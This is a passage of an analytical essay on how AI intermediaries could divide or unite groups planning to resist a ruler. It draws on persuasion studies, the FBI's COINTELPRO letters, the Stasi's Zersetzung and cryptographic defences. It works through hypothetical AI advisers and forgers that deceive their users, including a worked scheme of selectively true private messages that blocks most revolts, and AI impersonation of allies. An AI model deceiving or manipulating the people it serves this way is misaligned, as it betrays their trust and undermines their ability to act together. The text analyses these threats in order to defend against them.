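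These assistants were biased on purpose, but Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that ordinary ones tend to make people sound firmer. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited AI versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. On 0–100 scales, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, but 3.7 points less angry.

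This suggests that everyday AI use could make vague promises look firm, rather than make firm promises vague. Writers who sounded unsure in their own words gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. This would make a hesitant ally harder to tell from a determined one. If B relies on A's tone to judge whether A will come, an assistant that makes every promise sound firm could lead B to resist alone. Removing the anger from a victim's appeal to someone who has accepted a bribe could also weaken it.

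Writers did little to prevent these changes. They edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. Most said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme, but warning them that it might didn't change how they edited or which version they preferred. Röttger and colleagues also cite evidence that models sometimes alter meaning when asked only to correct grammar. People with more at stake might check more carefully.

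Developers can test a model for a general slant, as *IssueBench* (2025) does with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests covering 212 political issues. Such a test would be much less likely to catch a model that weakened promises only when members of one group wrote to members of another about a planned revolt.

Suggested replies can also change the mood of a conversation. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text, and randomly gave some participants access to short replies suggested by Google's software. The more of these replies people used, the more cooperative their partners found them. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions rated that partner as less cooperative, whether or not they were right. Their guesses were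 only weakly related to actual use.

In a second experiment with 291 pairs, the researchers chose the tone of the suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive ones. The difference came from the suggestions people sent, since the messages they wrote themselves hardly changed. An AI could therefore damage relations between A and B by suggesting slightly colder replies to each side. It could also do so without changing their messages, by leading each side to suspect that a machine had written the other's.

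### Changing what the receiver reads

Summaries of a discussion can mislead people about how many others support a plan. Suppose ten factions debate whether to resist, and seven say yes. A summary that gave equal space to both sides would make them look evenly split. Each faction might then doubt that enough of the others would join, even though every statement in the summary was accurate.

Researchers can measure this kind of distortion if they have the original opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, did so for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that reads a small group's opinions and writes a statement for its members to endorse. They used software that represents a text's meaning as a point in space to measure how close each statement was to the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29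 percent of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After members criticised these statements, the minority's weight rose to 0.36 in the revised versions.

These summaries were close to proportional because the system's designers wanted them to be fair. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that the machine predicts how each member would rank the possible statements and then combines the rankings as in an election. Designers could deliberately amplify the minority by changing the rule for combining the rankings. Someone who controls the machine could thus give a few reluctant factions more influence over the summary without inventing any opinions.

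Readers who see only the summary can't tell which rule the AI used, but reading a sample of the original messages would help. If the summary reports an even split but nine of ten randomly chosen messages support resistance, the summary is probably wrong. This check requires that the AI not choose the sample, because it could pick messages that match its summary.

### Privately advising each side

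An adviser can coordinate people without the power to give them orders. Robert Aumann, whose doubts about the stag hunters' promises were discussed earlier, described how in 1974. The adviser chooses a plan and privately tells each person only their own part. If each person does best by following the advice as long as the others follow theirs, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Traffic lights work similarly. A driver who sees green does best to go because drivers on the other road see red.

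When the ruler robs both groups, group A will follow advice to resist if it thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that group B received the same advice and will follow it. A will follow advice to submit if it thinks the chance that B will resist is below 1/3. An adviser can therefore get the groups to resist together by telling both to resist, or keep them from doing so by telling both to submit. But groups that can talk to each other may agree to ignore advice to submit.

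A more careful adviser would plan for this. In adversarial information design, the designer decides who learns what and assumes that people will respond in whichever reasonable way suits the designer least. The economists Mathevet, Perego and Taneva studied such problems in *On Information Design in Games* (2020), where the designer influences what people believe about one another's beliefs as well as about the facts. Inostroza and Pavan found that a designer who makes public announcements does best by getting everybody to take the same action while leaving them partly uncertain about the facts and about one another's reasons.

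Private messages can do more damage. Suppose, in an invented case, that an AI knows each night whether the palace guard is present, but the groups don't. Over 16 nights, the guard is away on nine and present on seven, and any revolt fails when the guard is present. Each night is a separate chance to revolt, with the usual payoffs: 7 for each group if a joint revolt succeeds, 4 for a group that resists and fails, and 5 for a group that stays at home. Without advice, the groups can revolt together every night, because their 9 in 16 chance of success is well above the 1/3 needed to make a joint revolt better than staying at home.

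The AI could instead send the messages below. Both groups know how often it sends each combination, but neither sees what the other receives.

| Nights | Guard | Message to A | Message to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Present | The guard is probably there | The guard is probably there | Both stay at home |
| 3 | Away | The guard is probably there | The guard has gone, but A will probably stay at home | Both stay at home |
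| 3 | Away | The guard has gone, but B will probably stay at home | The guard is probably there | Both stay at home |
| 1 | Away | The guard has gone, and B may come | The guard has gone, but A will probably stay at home | A resists alone and fails |
| 1 | Away | The guard has gone, but B will probably stay at home | The guard has gone, and A may come | B resists alone and fails |
| 1 | Away | The guard has gone, and B may come | The guard has gone, and A may come | The revolt succeeds |

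On ten nights, A hears that the guard is probably there, and the guard is away on three of them. Even if A were sure that B would come, its chance of success would be only 30 percent, so it stays at home. The same is true of B. On four nights, A hears that B will probably stay at home. B comes on only one of them, so A stays at home on all four. On the two nights when A hears that B may come, B comes on one of them. A 1 in 2 chance is enough for A, so it goes on both nights.

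The revolt succeeds on only one of the nine nights when it could have, because the AI gives each group a different part of the truth. None of the messages is false. The guard is there on seven of the ten nights when A hears that it probably is, and B stays at home on three of the four nights when the AI predicts that it will.

The AI would do much less harm if it had to address both groups together. It could tell them "the guard is probably there" on all seven nights when the guard was there and on three of the nine when the guard was away. If it gave a fourth misleading warning, the chance that the guard was away after a warning would rise to 4 in 11, which is above 1/3, and the groups would ignore the warnings. The revolt would therefore succeed on at least six of the nine nights. If the groups could compare their private messages, it could succeed on all nine, because at least one group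 always knows when the guard is away.

The result also depends heavily on how much A trusts the warnings. The more A suspects that they have nothing to do with the guard, the closer it stays to its original estimate of a 9 in 16 chance that the guard is away. If A were 80 percent sure the warnings were informative, it would put that chance at about 35 percent and go, provided it expected its ally to come. To stay at home, it would have to be about 87 percent sure they were informative. The AI would need less trust if it misled people less. If every warning were true, 41 percent would be enough, but then the AI would not be preventing any revolts that would have succeeded.

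### How persuasive an AI adviser could be

A real adviser could also argue with people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how AI does this. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their view on a political issue. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In one test, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

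The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. More persuasive models tended to make more false claims, but the falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up made it no more convincing. Extra training made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so a ruler would not need the most advanced AI.

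If an adviser could lower A's estimate of B's chance of resisting by 9.4 points, the estimate could fall from 40 percent to below A's threshold. But agreeing with a policy is different from predicting what an ally will do, and A may know B well. Knowledge seems to protect people from persuasion only a little. Another study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI outdid people by 7.0 points when persuading those who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points when persuading those who knew more.

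The AI systems in that study beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. B could therefore lose an argument with A's adviser despite having the better case, because the adviser can say much more. Limiting the length and speed of an adviser's replies might remove much of this advantage.

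AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that an honest assistant could help a resistance by turning sympathisers into participants. The study did not test whether AI could talk supporters out of acting, and signing a petition is far safer than joining a revolt.

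### AI that helps people agree

The strongest evidence that AI can bring people together comes from Tessler and colleagues' experiments with the Habermas Machine, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The machine wrote several group statements, the members ranked them, and everyone criticised the winner so the machine could revise it.

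People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Discussion through the machine also reduced disagreement. Within groups, the majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the process may matter more than the AI.

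An opposition does not always need agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the researcher Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Two frightened groups might endorse a statement recommending patience, even though both would gain by resisting. The Habermas Machine also collects people's opinions, whereas groups planning a revolt need to know what the others will do.

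Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation became no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator steered the result, so their approval was a poor guide to whether the AI was neutral.

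AI participants can influence a group without any official role. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) finds that a small proportion of AI agents can speed up agreement without changing what people agree on. It recommends keeping the proportion low where people want their shared decisions to remain their own.

Whether the AI assists the whole group or individual members also seems to matter. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people worked in groups whose members had received different information about the candidates they were comparing. Groups were better at bringing out the facts about the best candidate when the AI assisted the whole group than when it assisted members individually or when they had no AI. The palace guard example has the same structure, because its groups can succeed every time the guard is away if they combine what each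 of them knows.

The Habermas Machine, too, begins by collecting opinions privately, but everyone then sees the same statements and can rank and criticise them. A mediator that gave A and B different statements could use the same technology to divide them. Whether an AI helps or harms an opposition therefore depends on the AI's goals and on how easily people can check its work. Two groups that suspect their adviser could ask it to address them together, and they could read each other's original messages before an important decision. They would still need to compare what they had received in a way the AI could not alter.

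## Faking: invented people, forged messages and lost trust

When an AI delays or rewrites a message, the sender still has the original, so the sender and recipient can discover the delay or change by comparing what was sent with what arrived. If an AI forges a letter from B to A, B has no original to compare it with and may never learn that the letter exists.

### What a forger can gain

Suppose the ruler robs both groups, with the usual payoffs, and both are inclined to stay at home. A forger writes to A in B's name, promising that B will be at the gate on Friday. If A believes the letter, A goes alone, fails and ends up with 4 instead of 5, and the ruler learns that A was willing to fight. The forger must deceive only one side, because if B also received and believed a forged promise from A, both groups would come and the revolt would succeed.

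A forged message of withdrawal can separate groups that already trust each other. Suppose B really has promised to come, and A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B will keep its word. A second letter arrives in B's name, saying that B has made a deal with the palace. If A thinks this letter is equally likely to be real or forged, its estimate falls to 45 percent, which is still above its threshold of 1/3, so A still goes. If A thinks the letter is two-thirds likely to be real, the estimate falls to 30 percent and A stays at home.

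Forged withdrawals may be easier to believe than forged promises. In Farrell and Rabin's account, listeners ask why a speaker would want them to believe something, and a group that meant to fight would rarely have a reason to say it had given up. The lie can also damage later attempts to coordinate. If B goes to the gate and finds nobody there, B will conclude that A broke its word and will more readily believe the next report that A has changed sides.

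A forger can gain even from being caught. Once people know that some promises are forged, they have to discount the genuine ones too.

### When genuine promises stop working

Suppose B keeps a genuine promise to resist nine times in ten, and a group named on a forged promise never resists. If a share *f* of all promises are forged, the chance that the apparent sender will resist is 0.9 × (1 − *f*). With a threshold of 1/3, promises stop working once 63 percent of them are forged.

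Harsher punishment lowers that figure sharply. If resisting alone leaves a group with 1 instead of 4, its threshold rises to 2/3, and 26 percent is enough. The last row of the table represents a punishment such as prison, which is worse for a group than losing everything it owns.

| What a group has after resisting alone | Resistance threshold | Share of fakes at which promises stop working | Fakes needed for every 100 genuine promises |
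|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 63% | 170 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 26% | 35 |
| −5 | 5/6 | 7% | 8 |

The more A would lose by trusting a false promise, the surer it has to be that a promise is real before acting on it, and a few forgeries can remove that certainty. So a dictator with prisons needs far fewer forgeries than an AI that can't punish anyone. If the punishment meant A had to be more than 9/10 sure, A would stay at home even without forgeries.

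These figures probably overstate how well promises withstand fakes. B keeps its promise partly because it expects A to believe it, so B is less likely to come if it suspects that A will dismiss the letter as a forgery. Suppose this doubt cut B's reliability from 90 to 60 percent. Under the mild punishment, promises would then fail if 44 percent of letters were fake. With a threshold of 2/3, they would fail even if no letters were fake.

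A's trust in B's promises depends on the share it believes are fake, whatever the true share. A ruler could forge three letters, claim to have forged hundreds, and leave the groups to wonder which ones. But a forger who wants to lure A into resisting alone needs A to trust what it reads. These two aims conflict, but either outcome hurts the groups, because A resists alone if it believes the forgery and trusts B's next genuine promise less if it discovers it.

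### The FBI's forged letters

Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI ran secret programmes, called COINTELPRO, to disrupt American political groups. The targets included communists, the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and reported in *COINTELPRO* (1976) that the Bureau had approved 2,370 actions. The committee found that about 28 percent of the Bureau's efforts aimed to set a group's members against one another or to turn possible allies into enemies.

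Some of these efforts relied on invented organisations. FBI informants founded a Klan group to draw members away from a larger one. The new group grew to 250 people, some of whom did not know who was behind it. For at least two years, the Bureau also sent out newsletters attacking the Communist Party in the name of a socialist committee that had no members.

Agents also falsely labelled people as informers, a technique known as the "snitch jacket". One target was a man in San Diego who advised young men about the military draft. Federal agents had arrested two draft resisters shortly after he learned where they were, and a real informer remarked at a meeting that this was strange. The man's colleagues then shunned him. The FBI also used the technique in groups known to have murdered informers. In another operation, fourteen field offices interviewed contacts of the Revolutionary Union at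 the same time to suggest that informers had reached the group's upper ranks.

The best-documented case is the split in the Black Panther Party, a Black revolutionary organisation. In early 1970, one of its leaders, Huey Newton, was in prison in California, and another, Eldridge Cleaver, was in Algeria. The Church Committee describes how the FBI sent Cleaver an anonymous letter saying that party leaders in California were undermining him. Cleaver assumed that Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, had written it, and he expelled three of the party's international representatives. The FBI then forged a letter from Matthews to the party's chief of staff, saying that Cleaver had lost his grip. It told its man in Paris to post the letter while Matthews was passing through.

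Cleaver telephoned headquarters to check and spoke to Matthews, and party officials apparently compared the two letters. They could tell that something was wrong, but not who was responsible. Some leaders suspected the FBI or the CIA, but others blamed Panthers in Paris, and suspicion eventually settled on members in Europe.

In December 1970, the FBI's Los Angeles office proposed more letters because Newton and Cleaver were far apart and had little personal contact. Agents then wrote to both men, posing as students, white revolutionaries, Puerto Rican allies and fellow Panthers. Wiretaps gave them private details to include. Newton's brother received a warning of a murder plot so specific that he thought an insider must have written it, and Newton decided the party had an informer.

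The forgeries also helped the FBI gather information. One letter in Matthews's name prompted Cleaver to telephone Newton, and the FBI listened in. In its next forgery, signed as the editor of the party's newspaper, the FBI mentioned the call and told Cleaver that Newton was lying to him. Two days after the FBI approved that letter, Cleaver criticised the party's leadership on television, and Newton expelled him. Kathleen Cleaver, Eldridge's wife, testified in 1976 that the letters and the situation around them had made it unclear whom to believe.

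The documents prove that the FBI sent these letters and that their targets acted on some of them, but not how much of the split the letters caused. Newton was already expelling members who questioned him, and the FBI had a motive to take the credit, since agents often received a commendation or a bonus for good results. Headquarters also told field offices to count doubtful cases as successes. Even so, the offices reported results for only 22 percent of actions (527).

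In Chicago, the FBI tried to turn the Blackstone Rangers, an armed gang, against the Panthers by sending the gang's leader an anonymous letter saying the Panthers planned to kill him. The Church Committee found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes. The two groups already had reason to fight, because a Ranger had reportedly shot a Panther several weeks before the FBI approved the letter.

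A forger who succeeds only 22 percent of the time may still do damage by sending many letters. If each letter had an independent 22 percent chance of doing damage, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one of ten letters did. In practice, the chances are not independent, since a clumsy letter can expose the others. But Newton and Cleaver received many letters over about a year, and their early suspicion of the FBI did not protect them from the later ones.

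### The Stasi's Zersetzung

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, wrote similar methods into its regulations. By the mid-1970s, Western countries were watching East Germany more closely, and its rulers wanted repression to look less public and less brutal. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2025), from Brandenburg's office on the legacy of the dictatorship, explains that the rulers did not intend to give up repression. The Stasi's Directive 1/76 therefore called for more Zersetzung, or "decomposition", which meant provoking, exploiting and deepening differences among opponents.

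In Zersetzung, Stasi officers first gathered information about a person's family, friends and colleagues and then drew up a plan of measures, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records. Uniklinikum Jena's *Decomposition of personalities (Stasi term "Zersetzung")* lists anonymous letters, telegrams and telephone calls, rumours, compromising photographs and the use of informers. Officers could also pretend that a Stasi operation had been exposed.

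The same list includes keeping groups busy with their internal problems. The Stasi could do this without convincing anyone of a particular lie. If ten people spend their weekly meeting arguing about which of them is the informer, they get no planning done, even if they identify the right person.

These sources show what the Stasi told its officers to do and how, but not how well it worked. The Stasi also watched its targets, summoned them for questioning and sabotaged their careers, so a group that broke up might have done so even without forged letters. Zersetzung did not prevent the mass protests of 1989, though it may have delayed them.

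### Posts written by Chinese officials

Forgers can also invent a crowd. In China, people have long suspected the government of paying commenters to pose as ordinary citizens. These commenters are nicknamed the "50 cent party" after their supposed fee per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identified 43,757 such posts in emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people. Government offices and their staff wrote nearly all of them. The study found no sign that anyone earned 50 cents a post or that software wrote the posts.

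Almost none of the posts argued with the government's critics. About 80 percent praised the country, its revolutionary heroes or similar subjects. The posts came in bursts, often around events that might bring people together. After deadly riots in Shanshan, in the far west of China, in 2013, the Zhanggong office reported the same evening that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, assuming that other places produced them at a similar rate per internet user.

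This estimate measures effort, and King and colleagues say they could not determine how much the posts distracted anyone. More than half of the posts with a known location were on government websites, where few people would have been planning a protest.

The study also shows how badly people can misjudge who is fake. In a sample of posts by people accused by other users of belonging to the 50 cent party, 65 percent insulted foreign countries or argued about politics. None of the 200 leaked posts in a random sample did either, so the fabricated posts looked nothing like what people expected. The accused included a former chief economist of the World Bank, a comedian and a blogger known for criticising the government. Knowing that the government fabricated opinions had led people to distrust real ones.

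### Passing as a person, and as a particular person

The FBI approved about three actions a week over fifteen years. An AI could write a letter for every one of those actions in an afternoon. It could also answer the replies, which few anonymous letter writers had to do.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether people could tell an AI from a person. Participants exchanged text messages with one of each at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when its instructions told it to play a shy young person who used slang, and 36 percent of the time without that character. For a simple chatbot from the 1960s, the figure was 23 percent. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.5.

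Most people made small talk, which didn't help them much. Saying something strange, or telling the AI to ignore its instructions, worked better, but few people tried either. Jones and Bergen found no consistent sign that people who knew more about language models did better.

These participants were strangers, whereas an AI impersonating B would have to fool somebody who knows how B writes and what the two have been through. An AI that already handles their mail has samples of B's writing and a record of their shared history, much as the wiretaps gave the FBI details that only an insider should have known. A question about a shared memory will catch the AI only if neither person ever wrote or said the answer where the AI could access it.

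A telephone call used to be a good way to check whether a letter was genuine. Cleaver could recognise Matthews's voice even though the FBI was listening. Voice cloning has weakened this check. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time. They recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A long call between old friends would be harder to fake than a recording, but few people planning a revolt want to make long calls.

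### Invented crowds and real employees

One AI could also play many people at once. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that keep separate identities for long periods, remember past conversations, join online communities and create a false impression of agreement. The paper describes this danger without measuring it, but simple arithmetic shows how it could affect a coalition.

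Suppose an online group has 40 real members and 60 invented ones, and 20 of the real members say they will come to a protest. If all the invented members say so too, the group seems to have 80 volunteers, but only about 18 people turn up, fewer than 1 in 4 of those who promised. If the invented members all decline instead, only 20 percent of the group appears willing to come, although half of the real members are.

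Governments already use AI to help run invented organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for and did their research in good faith. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

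The Iranian campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) similarly reports that, across the campaigns OpenAI investigated, stories placed in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than posts from fake accounts.

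OpenAI had to investigate because the reports the operators used ChatGPT to write for their superiors were poor evidence. Like the FBI's field offices, the operators had a reason to make their work sound successful.

The comments probably failed because nobody had a reason to listen to the people who seemed to have written them. The articles relied on a news outlet's reputation, and the research centre relied on its employees' sincerity. Those employees were real people, so proof that an account belonged to a human would not have exposed the operation. An opposition could face the same problem if an AI founded a sympathetic organisation, recruited real supporters and then called them away on the day of the revolt.

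### Promises that anyone can disown

Forgeries also help people escape the consequences of what they really did. As the public learns how convincing fakes can be, a liar can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this idea with more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, some of whom then falsely claimed the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video. Written messages, which most coalitions rely on, may therefore be the easiest to disown. Such claims may also become more effective against video as people become more familiar with AI-generated video.

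In a coalition, forgery helps members who break their promises. Suppose again that groups keep nine genuine promises in ten. If one promise in ten is forged, then out of 100 promises, 10 are forgeries that nobody keeps and 9 are genuine but broken. More than half of the groups that fail to appear therefore never promised anything. If 26 percent of promises are forged, that share rises to 78 percent. A group that took the ruler's money can stay at home and plausibly claim that somebody forged its letter.

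This undermines Weingast's solution to divide and conquer, in which each group defends the other only as long as the other has always defended it. B can still see that A stayed at home, but it can't tell whether A betrayed it or never knew about the plan. If B ends the alliance whenever A fails to appear, a single forgery can destroy it, but if B accepts every excuse, A can take the bribe each time without losing its ally. This damage starts at a much lower level of forgery than the 63 percent at which promises stop working in a single round.

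### Whether fakes persuade anyone

Some researchers think people worry too much about AI fakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that AI will do little to increase the influence of false information. False stories are already plentiful and easy to produce, but most people see few of them and mainly get their news from sources they trust. Demand limits how far misinformation spreads, so producing more of it won't necessarily enlarge its audience.

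Much of the evidence on mass campaigns fits this view. The Iranian comments drew little notice, and nobody has shown that the 448 million Chinese posts a year change what people do. Persuading a large public with fakes looks hard, although the experiments with chatbots found that AI can shift opinions in open argument.

The argument is much weaker for a small group whose members depend on one another. A newspaper reader can ignore a stranger's comment and look up the same event elsewhere. But when A wants to know whether B will come on Friday, B is the only reliable source, and A will read any letter that seems to come from B. To keep A home that day, the forger only has to make A doubt that B will come, not change A's politics.

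Small groups have defences that the public lacks. Their members know one another's habits, can ask questthat a stranger could not answer, and can meet. Recognising a forgery may even unite them if they agree on who sent it. The Panthers had some of these advantages and still split, but their leaders, Newton and Cleaver, were on different continents and relied on letters and a tapped telephone. The FBI's Los Angeles office saw that distance as an opportunity. It would have had fewer chances to deceive the two men if they had met every week.

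## Authenticated digital channels and what they guarantee

Most of the forgeries described so far would fail on an authenticated channel, where the receiver can check who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Billions of people already have such a channel on their phones. However, these channels don't stop an AI from delaying a message, and they don't show A whether B will keep its word.

### Signatures and encryption

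A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can work out from a message, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. RSA, one of the oldest signature systems, is simple enough to try with small numbers. Suppose B publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "4", B multiplies seven 4s together, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, A multiplies three 16s together, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to "5", the check would still give 4 and A would see the mismatch.

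A forger could work out B's secret 7 by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys are safe only because they use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. Real systems also sign a short fingerprint of the message instead of the whole text.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the receiver's device can unscramble it. The company carrying the message sees who it is for but can't read it or usefully change it. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green recalls that this protection once required specialist software that few people used. Around 2011, messaging apps such as Signal, iMessage and WhatsApp began making it the default.

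Both tools depend on A having B's real public key. In practice, A's app gets the key from the company's directory, and whoever controls the directory could supply a different one. An AI that did this could decrypt B's messages, read or rewrite them, and encrypt them again for A, and both phones would still show the conversation as secure.

A and B can rule this out by meeting and comparing a number that their phones derive from the two keys. If the numbers match, nobody has swapped their keys. Few people make this check, but that may be enough to discourage mass interference. If one pair in twenty compares keys, an AI that swapped the keys of 100 pairs would have less than a 1 percent chance of going unnoticed. If it swapped the keys of only five pairs, it would have a 77 percent chance, so organisers cannot rely on other people's checks and have to compare keys themselves.

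A key transparency log automates part of this work. The company publishes every user's key in a record that it can add to but not secretly rewrite, and each phone regularly checks its own entry. To give A a false key for B, the company would have to put that key in the log, where B's phone would find it. The company could still try to show A and B different versions of the log, so outside auditors compare versions. The warning may also come too late, since a key swapped on Thursday night can cause harm by Friday noon.

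### Proving that an account belongs to a person

None of these tools would have exposed the 60 invented members of the online group described earlier, because an AI can create 60 keys as easily as one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted institution give each person one credential, perhaps after seeing them in person. The holder can then show an online service that a real person is behind an account without revealing who they are. A service that accepts only one account per credential can keep out invented crowds while letting its members remain anonymous.

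People could still lend or sell their credentials. In the earlier example, only about 18 of 80 apparent volunteers turned up, because 60 did not exist. If credentials forced the ruler to hire real people instead, and only ten could be found, there would be 30 apparent volunteers, and about 18, or 60 percent, would come. That is a large improvement, but a rich ruler could hire more than ten.

An opposition faces a bigger difficulty if the government issues the credentials, because it could create extra ones for its own agents and refuse them to its critics. Credentials would also have been useless against the FBI's informants or the Russian research centre's local staff, because they were all real people.

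| Tool | Known sender | Unaltered text | One account per person | Assured delivery | Knowledge that others received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes, if the reader has the right key | Yes, once signed | No | No | Only through signed receipts, which can also go missing |
| End-to-end encryption | Only if the app has the right key | Yes, between the two devices | No | No | No |
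| Comparing keys in person | Yes, it ties a key to someone the reader has met | Only together with a signature or encryption | Only in a group whose members have all met | No | No |
| Key transparency log | It exposes a false key, sometimes too late | No | No | No | No, though everyone can see the same keys |
| Personhood credential | No, it shows that there is a person but not which one | No | Yes, unless people lend or sell theirs | No | No |

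The last two columns are nearly empty because cryptographic checks apply only to messages that arrive. Cryptography can still make a missing message easier to notice. If B numbers its messages and A receives 1, 2 and 4, A knows that one is missing. Members of a group chat can also include a fingerprint of the conversation so far in each message, so that anyone who sees a different conversation will find out. But these methods reveal a gap only when a later message gets through, so they can't show that the last message is missing, and the two generals would have the same problem even if they signed their letters.

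Signed receipts are still useful. An AI can delete a receipt but can't forge one, so it can't trick B into thinking that A has the plan when A doesn't.

### What signatures add when some members are traitors

A signature also lets A prove to others that B made a promise. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how much this matters. Several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some may be traitors who tell different generals different things. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, that plan must be the one he ordered.

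With three generals, a single traitor can prevent agreement. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether his colleague is lying or the commander gave two different orders. If he ignores his colleague, a treacherous commander can split the two lieutenants, but if he believes his colleague, a treacherous lieutenant can make him disobey a loyal commander. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so ten generals can cope with three traitors but not four.

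This is true even though the generals always know who sent each messenger, because they have no proof of what a third person said. If the commander signs his orders, the other lieutenant can't invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them, see that he is a traitor, and both follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating.

In a larger army, each general who receives a signed order adds his own signature and passes it on. To cope with three traitors, the generals need four rounds. Any order that first appears in the fourth round carries four signatures, at least one of them from a loyal general who would already have passed it to everybody. All the loyal generals therefore end up with the same set of orders. *Lamport's Byzantine Consensus algorithm with Signatures* puts the new requirement at two more generals than there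 are traitors, since a single loyal general would have nobody to agree with, so a group of ten can cope with eight traitors.

Digital signatures would help against the AI adviser that privately gave groups A and B different parts of the truth about the palace guard. If the adviser had to sign its advice, each group could prove to the other what the adviser had told it, as long as the adviser couldn't block messages between them.

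This result is of limited use to an opposition because it assumes that every message arrives and that a general who gets no message can tell that none was sent. An AI that filters messages violates both assumptions. The result also guarantees only that loyal generals will agree, which may not be enough for a revolt to succeed. If the ruler has bribed eight of ten groups, signatures let the other two agree, but a revolt that needs five groups will still fail.

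### Why a signed promise is still only a promise

A signature shows that A made a promise, but not that A wants to keep it. In the example where the ruler pays A, a selfish A has 9 if it stands aside and 7 if it joins a successful resistance. Signing changes neither number, so A could sign the promise and still stay at home.

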